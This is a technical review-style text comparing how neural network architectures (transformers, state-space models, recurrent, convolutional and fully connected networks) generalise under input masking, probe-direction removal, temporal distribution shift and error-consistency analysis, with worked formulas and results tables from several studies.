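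Masked training rewards formulas that reach further back. Suppose q₈ is missing and the network has to predict q₉ under the same addition rule. Since q₈ = q₇ + q₆, it can skip the missing value:

q₉ = q₈ + q₇ = 2q₇ + q₆

On a valid sequence such as 3, 5, 8, 13, both formulas give 13. They differ only when the values don't follow the rule. In related experiments with a single rule, Chen and colleagues confirmed that transformers use such alternatives when recent values are missing. The two networks that failed the test may use a similar alternative even when every value is visible.

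The usual remedy is to train with masks, so that the network has already encountered masking before the test. But in two of these four runs, this training also changed how the network computes its answers on complete input, which is a serious problem for the remedy. With so few runs, the true proportion could be quite different.

The same study shows how masks could compare the biases of different architectures. Some rules that use three earlier values have an equivalent that uses only two. If each value is the sum of the three before it, then:

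q_t = q_{t−1} + q_{t−2} + q_{t−3} = 2q_{t−1} − q_{t−4}

Transformers tended to learn the two-value formula when it reached only a few steps further back than the original rule, and the original rule when the formula reached at least nine steps further back. Using fewer values reduces the work attention has to do, even if those values are further back. For the rule above, a recurrent network would have to store four recent values to use the two-value formula but only three to use the original, so it should tend to learn the original.

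Hiding q_{t−2} would harm only networks that use the original rule, and hiding q_{t−4} would harm only those that use the alternative. Chen and colleagues tested only transformers, so they left the prediction about recurrent networks untested. Which rule transformers use also depends on the training objective. They used the original rule throughout when training gave 40 times the usual weight to the first prediction, where the two-value formula isn't yet available.

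### Removing part of the internal state

Experimenters can also mask a network's internal activity. They first train a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads some quantity from the activity h. If the probe reads along a direction w of length one, they remove that direction while the network runs:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

A network may need a quantity even if it still does its task after we remove the direction a probe uses to read that quantity, as Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe*. Suppose a network stores the value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that direction leaves (0, y). A new probe can read y from the second copy, and the network may be able to do so too.

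Jiang trained small transformers, Mamba and Mamba-2 models, LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler relative of the LSTM) on three state-tracking tasks, which were parity, rearranging three objects, and reporting how deeply nested a bracket is. On parity and rearrangement, removing the probe's direction from a network's activity eliminated at most 4.9% of its accuracy above chance. New probes trained on the remaining activity worked about as well as the originals.

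Jiang therefore kept fitting a probe and removing its direction until no probe could beat chance, or until 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions were gone. As a control, Jiang removed the same number of random directions from other copies of the activity. The table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that each network lost, averaged over four runs. For brackets, it gives the loss after removing 32 directions, because removing 100 random ones was already very damaging.

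| Network | Parity | Three objects | Brackets, 32 directions | Brackets, 32 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 94.5% | 96.8% | 82.9% | 3.8% |
| Mamba | 46.4% | 97.4% | 56.4% | 3.2% |
| Mamba-2 | 97.2% | 98.1% | 67.2% | 1.0% |
| LSTM | 96.5% | 92.5% | 57.1% | 28.1% |
| GRU | 77.9% | 85.3% | 72.6% | 14.0% |

On parity and rearrangement, removing random directions lowered performance by at most 3.9%, so the networks did depend on the activity that the probes had found. The small losses from removing one direction had been misleading. Removing random directions measures how much damage comes from the intervention itself, as a familiar filler would in an input test.

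The table doesn't show a clear difference in bias between the families. Mamba's figure on parity is low, but it varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 40 points). After 23 removals in one run, no linear probe could recover the parity from the layer, but the model still did the task perfectly well, so it may have stored the answer in a non-linear form.

A larger Mamba shows how far the methods can disagree about one model. Jiang fine-tuned a pretrained Mamba with 130 million parameters on parity. Removing a single direction near the end of the network cost 0.02% of its accuracy, while removing up to 256 directions cost 89%. Jiang also used patching, which restores activity from a clean run, as Arora and colleagues did with their recall networks. The recovery score compares the output score for the correct answer in three runs:

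recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Jiang restored the whole activity vector at one position in the second-to-last block. On average, this patch recovered 97.5% of the score lost by corrupting the input on parity, and 98.4% on brackets. For example, if the score is 6 on the clean input, −2 on the corrupted one and 5.8 after patching, recovery is 7.8/8 = 97.5%.

Patching shows that the restored activity is enough to produce the right answer, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. High recovery is also less surprising this late in the network, because only one block remains that could change the result.

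The architectures do differ in where they hold the state. On parity and rearrangement, the state became readable gradually over the transformer's layers, but mainly at the last layer in Mamba and the recurrent networks. On brackets, the transformer's first layer was enough, while the other networks built up the answer more slowly. This fits the designs, because nesting depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, which one attention layer can compute. But the layer where a quantity is easiest to read isn't always the one where removing it does the most damage. In a 12-layer pretrained transformer tested on brackets, probes worked best at the last layer, while removing one direction did the most harm four layers earlier.

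### Crossing architecture, mask and shift

None of these studies applies the same masking test to a bottlenecked autoencoder, an LSTM, a state-space model and a transformer. Jiang's study comes closest, but it includes no autoencoder and masks only internal activity. Malik and colleagues compare a state-space model with transformers and convolutional networks, using models that others had trained.

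One task could test all four designs. Each network would receive 64 time steps of readings from ten noisy sensors that record three hidden variables, along with a symbol shown at one of the steps. At the end, it would output the symbol and the sensor readings without the noise. The readings are redundant, which suits a bottleneck, while the symbol requires memory or lookup. The autoencoder would receive all 64 steps at once, so a longer gap would also hide more of its input.

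The networks should have similar parameter counts, the same data and objective, and equal tuning. Half of each design's runs would train with masks and half without. With ten seeds for each version, that makes 80 networks. The masks and shifts vary only at test time, so adding more of them takes little extra compute.

The masks would vary in three ways:

- Share and place: one or several sensors throughout, or every sensor early or late in the sequence.
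- Length: gaps of 1, 10 or 50 steps.
- Filler: zeros, averages, deletion where the design allows it, or ordinary readings from another sequence. Ordinary readings look familiar one at a time, though the joins may not.

Two shifts would then test whether the masking results predict how well the networks generalise. In one, the symbol appears earlier than in any training sequence, and in the other, the sensors vary in a direction absent from training. Experimenters should write down the expected ranking of the networks before testing the shifts, then score each network against the best prediction possible from the visible input.

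| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Networks that tie on complete input lose equal amounts under every mask and shift | the uniform-gap explanation |
| Long gaps hurt the SSM most, missing sensors make the autoencoder wrong about visible ones, and each then does worst on the matching shift | the distinct-bias explanation |
| The designs differ with zeros but not with ordinary readings as filler | surprise at the mask |
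| One design does best under every mask and shift | general robustness, which neither explanation predicts |
| Runs of one design differ as much as the designs do | chance differences between runs |

The networks trained with masks need a further check, because masked training may have changed how they compute their answers. Comparing them with the unmasked runs on complete sequences of random values, as Chen and colleagues did, would show whether it did.

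## Photographs and reviews from later years

An experimenter who masks an input decides what changes and by how much. Real data change in many ways at once. In school portraits, for example, hairstyles, clothes and cameras all changed over the twentieth century. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, tested whether some architectures cope with such changes better than others. They used three collections:

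- Yearbook has 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. The network labels each portrait male or female.
- Amazon Reviews has 300,000 product reviews from 2014 to 2023. The network predicts the star rating, from one to five, from the text.
- The preprint collection has titles and abstracts of scientific papers from 2000 to 2025. The network decides which of seven subjects each paper belongs to.

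The portrait experiments used fully connected networks, convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers, each trained from scratch in three sizes. They also used nine frozen pretrained image encoders, with only a final layer trained on top. For the texts, every trained network received word vectors from the same frozen language model, RoBERTa. A fully connected network read the average of these vectors, which discards word order, while convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers read them in sequence.

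### Training cutoff against test year

Holzinger and Colletti trained each model repeatedly, each time on all the data up to a later cutoff, and tested every version on every period. Suppose there are three periods and a model has these (invented) accuracies:

| Trained on data up to | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Period 2 | 89% | 92% | 85% |
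| Period 3 | 88% | 91% | 94% |

If M_ij is the accuracy of the version with cutoff i on period j, the decay is:

decay = mean of M_ii − mean of M_ij over all j > i

The first mean, the in-distribution accuracy, is (90 + 92 + 94)/3 = 92%. The second, the accuracy for the periods after each cutoff, is (80 + 70 + 85)/3 ≈ 78.3%. The decay is therefore about 13.7 points.

The table shows the Yearbook results for some of the 21 models. The last column is not in the paper but follows from its figures. Guessing would score 50%, so a model that falls from 90% to 70% keeps 20 of its 40 points above chance, or half.

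| Model | In distribution | Later years | Decay | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, large | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 68% |
| Convolutional, medium | 92.3% | 78.4% | 13.9 | 67% |
| ResNet, medium | 88.9% | 75.8% | 13.1 | 66% |
| Fully connected, medium | 85.7% | 73.0% | 12.7 | 64% |
| Fully connected, small | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 63% |
| Vision transformer, medium | 76.2% | 66.1% | 10.1 | 61% |
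| ConvNeXt-S, frozen | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 69% |
| DINOv3-S, frozen | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

(The paper's text at one point gives 62.3% as the small fully connected network's starting accuracy, but according to its results table, that is the accuracy on later years.)

### Do stronger biases decay faster?

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that architectures' inductive biases do explain how networks generalise beyond their training distribution. In their account, a convolutional network's bias towards local patterns helps it find the details that best separate the classes in data from its training years. Those details are the first to stop separating the classes as fashions change. The small fully connected network has no such bias and its performance declines least, so they call it the steadiest model.

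Which network looks more robust depends on the measure. The medium convolutional network loses nearly twice as many points as the small fully connected one, but it keeps a larger share of its above-chance accuracy. The fully connected network looks better again when errors are counted, because its error rate grows only 1.2-fold, while the convolutional network's grows 2.8-fold, from 7.7% to 21.6%. A network that guessed at random would have no decay, so a small decay is not enough to call a model robust. DINOv3-S, which Holzinger and Colletti describe as the steadiest frozen encoder, loses half of its above-chance accuracy.

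If we assume that every model keeps 65% of its above-chance accuracy, we can predict the accuracy of all 21 models on later years to within 3 points. The Yearbook averages therefore look much like the shared accuracy curves found earlier in image classification, and they support the uniform-gap explanation better than the paper's own interpretation.

Network size also complicates that interpretation. The small fully connected network has about 98,000 weights, enough to connect only about 32 units to the 3,072 numbers in each picture. The medium and large versions also lack a spatial bias, yet they decay by 12.7 and 12.2 points, about as much as the small convolutional network (12.3). The small fully connected network's low decay is therefore more likely to come from its poor fit than from its lack of a spatial bias. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that capacity and inductive bias are partly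 confounded in their study. They also ran no formal significance tests and averaged over only five seeds for the portraits and three for the texts.

### Models that start level in the same year

Comparing models with the same starting accuracy avoids the choice of measure, since all the measures then give the same ranking. These models trained on portraits up to 1944:

| Model | Accuracy on 1944 | Accuracy on later years |
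|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, small | 95.0% | 79.1% |
| CLIP-B32, frozen | 94.3% | 69.9% |
| Fully connected, medium | 93.4% | 77.6% |
| EVA02-B, frozen | 93.1% | 67.9% |
| Vision transformer, medium | 92.6% | 71.4% |

No single curve fits these scores closely. An average year has only about 110 test portraits, so the starting scores have a standard error of about 2 points. That is too small to explain gaps of 6 to 11 points on later years.

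But the order doesn't fit the paper's interpretation either. The transformer and the frozen encoders lose the most, although the transformer has a weaker spatial bias and the frozen encoders should have more stable features. The fully connected network, which has no spatial bias, does almost as well as the convolutional one. This may be because the portraits are aligned. Eyes and hair appear at nearly the same pixels in every picture, so a network gains little from being able to recognise a pattern wherever it appears. Poor training could also explain the transformers' results. All the image models used the same optimiser without individual tuning, and the largest transformer was less accurate in distribution than the two smaller ones, which suggests it trained badly.

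These differences are hard to see in the averages, partly because the averages mix years of unequal difficulty. After training on data up to 1978, nearly all the models were more accurate on later portraits than on those from 1978. The small convolutional network's accuracy rose from 72.7% to 81.1%, while a frozen ResNet-50's fell from 72.7% to 70.7%.

The averages also give early cutoffs too much weight. A version trained up to 1905 is tested on more than a hundred later years, while one trained up to 2012 is tested only on 2013. About three quarters of the scores behind the later-years average come from the first half of the cutoffs, when the models had the least data. The decay therefore partly reflects how much data a design needs. The same problem affects the finding that all models approach chance on the most distant years, because only versions trained on the earliest few portraits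 can be tested a century ahead.

To explain the decay, Holzinger and Colletti also mapped which pixels most affected the networks' outputs. As the training cutoff moved from 1950 to 1970, the convolutional network's map narrowed to the eyes, while the fully connected network's stayed spread over the whole frame. This fits their account, but they didn't test whether the eyes cause the convolutional network's errors on later portraits. Covering the eyes in those portraits would test this directly.

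### Reviews and preprints

The Amazon results support the authors' reading more strongly. The measure is squared error in stars, averaged so that each rating from one to five stars counts equally. Always guessing three stars would score 2.0.

| Model | In distribution | Later reviews | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (small GRU) | 0.681 | 0.797 | 0.116 |
| Recurrent (medium LSTM) | 0.696 | 0.824 | 0.128 |
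| Transformer, small | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.090 |
| Fully connected, small | 0.766 | 0.841 | 0.075 |

The results are similar on a relative measure. On later reviews, the recurrent networks keep 90–92% of their improvement over always guessing three stars, the transformers about 93%, and the fully connected networks 93–94%. So the recurrent networks' performance declines faster, but the transformers, which also read words in order, hardly differ from the fully connected networks, which ignore order.

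The small transformer and the GRU have the lowest average errors on later reviews, contrary to Holzinger and Colletti's further claim that the models that fit best end up among the least accurate far enough ahead. The claim does hold for the recurrent networks trained only on the first half of 2014, whose average error on later reviews is 1.10, compared with 0.99 for the fully connected networks. From the 2017 cutoff onwards, the recurrent networks do better again. Too little training data could explain the 2014 result just as well as a change in language could.

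On the preprints, all four trained families started between 97.2% and 98.1% and lost 2.7 to 3.4 points. The score is the chance that a model ranks a paper on a subject above one that isn't on it, averaged over the subjects. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that RoBERTa's vectors already capture a paper's topic, so the architectures can add little. RoBERTa dates from 2019, so for earlier cutoffs its own training may have included text from the supposedly unseen years.

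The frozen encoder DeBERTa-v3 had the smallest increase in error on the reviews, 0.043, but one of the largest losses on the preprints, 6.5 points. The distinct-bias explanation predicts such reversals, but the encoders differ in pretraining as well as in architecture.

### Changing the road scene one factor at a time

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) varied several kinds of change separately to find out which ones hurt networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer on images of rural roads with other cars on dry summer days. They then changed one, two or three factors among the scene, season, weather, time of day, and whether the road had cars or animals on it.

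| Factors changed | Convolutional | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| One | 40.9% | 63.3% |
| Two | 40.7% | 56.3% |
| Three | 39.2% | 49.4% |

The two networks drive equally well in familiar conditions but differ by 22 points after one change, so a shared curve can't explain the gap. Across all changed conditions, the transformer averaged 57.2%, the convolutional network 40.4% and the fully connected network 36.9%. According to Mallak and Maalouf, the transformer and the convolutional network were the same size. The convolutional network's score hardly falls further after the first change, perhaps because it had already reached the bottom of the scale. Each test drive lasts less than seven seconds, so a car that barely steers could still complete some of them.

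Averaged over the models, moving from rural to urban roads and moving from day to night each reduced performance by about 31%. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by 10%, and rain by 7%. Combining urban roads with night reduced it by 29%, slightly less than either change alone, so the effects don't simply add up.

These averages can't show whether different factors hurt different designs, but one model's scores suggest that they do. This model is a transformer that receives features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained model, instead of raw images. Its score fell 8 points at night, to 92.1%, which is a far smaller drop than average, and 39 points on urban roads, to 60.6%, which is a larger drop than average. Pretraining could explain its strength at night, so we need the same breakdown for the convolutional network and the transformer trained from scratch. If the distinct-bias explanation is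 right, some factor should favour the convolutional network.

The choice of gap measure matters here too. A transformer that received 16 frames at a time scored 61.0% in familiar conditions and 60.5% after one change. Mallak and Maalouf call such models more resilient to the first change, but the single-frame transformer lost 36.7 points and still scored slightly higher after it.

### Which mistakes the models make

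Models with the same accuracy may have learned different solutions, and comparing their mistakes can reveal this.

Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, found that models made both shared and separate mistakes when naming the land cover in an aerial image of farmland. Each pixel records 204 wavelengths of light. Researchers usually pick test pixels at random, which in this image would put nearly half of them right next to a training pixel. Faghih and colleagues also built a stricter test in which no test pixel was next to a training pixel. Every model got 90 tuning trials, which made the comparison unusually fair.

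The measure was macro-F1, which averages accuracy-like scores over the classes, with 1 as perfect. With equal amounts of training data, SpectralFormer, a transformer, scored 0.955 on the random test, and ResNet1D, a convolutional network of similar size, scored 0.945. On the strict test, SpectralFormer scored 0.732 and ResNet1D scored 0.837. Attention may not be the cause of SpectralFormer's larger drop, because the model also took neighbouring pixels as input, and its score fell by 0.13 as that input grew from one pixel to a 5 × 5 square.

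The two best models on the strict test were ConvNeXt2D, which is convolutional, and S²Mamba, a state-space model. Their scores averaged over classes were nearly equal, at 0.848 and 0.847, but on 4,142 of the 39,191 test pixels only one of them was right. These disagreements favoured one model by 2.3 to 1, so it got about 1,600 more pixels right. We would need to know how often two runs of the same model disagree before attributing the difference to architecture.

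All ten models, including three that are not neural networks, misclassified the same 1,156 pixels in all five runs. Most of these shared mistakes labelled one type of land cover as another, but not the reverse. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the light recorded at those pixels is ambiguous, so a different architecture would not help.

To compare models by their mistakes, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency:

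κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of images. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, found that this measure is noisy. Even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval can span 0.2. When they reanalysed well-known experiments on distorted photographs, people still agreed with each other more than with any model, but many differences between models were not statistically significant.

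Unequal accuracy also limits κ. If people get 60% of pictures right and a network gets 10%, κ can't exceed 0.14, however similar their mistakes are. This limit matters for *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), which used the same photographs but grouped the distortions by how much they lowered people's accuracy. Convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers under mild distortion, but less human-like ones under severe distortion. Models from the same broad family also resembled each other more than they resembled models from other families.

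We would expect this reversal if the designs rely on different features. But under severe blur or noise, the convolutional networks' κ with people was close to zero, which could be partly due to low accuracy. Xu and colleagues also measured how often people and models choose the same wrong label, and the convolutional networks scored very low on that too. They note that training might explain the family resemblance. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) supports this caution. It compared convolutional networks and transformers trained only on one ImageNet collection. On pictures of objects broken into fragments, the convolutional networks scored 32.5% and the transformers 31.2%, which is not a significant difference.

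The direction of mistakes gives further evidence. Suppose a model labels 9% of cats as dogs and 5% of dogs as cats, a difference of 4 points. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, computed this difference for every pair among 16 classes of distorted pictures. People showed a difference in 71% of pairs, averaging 4 points. Three older convolutional networks were about as accurate as people but showed differences in only about 45% of pairs, and these were much larger. The number of pairs with a difference depends partly on how many answers each person or model gave, because rare confusions show up only in large samples. The size of the differences is firmer evidence, since every person's average was below those of the three networks.

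This contrast is clearer between people and machines than between architectures. Fifteen newer models, including vision transformers, differed from people in the same way, but training on distorted pictures changed the pattern a lot. Models trained on a single distortion or a mixture of noises had average differences of only about 3 points, which were smaller than people's but still occurred in fewer pairs.
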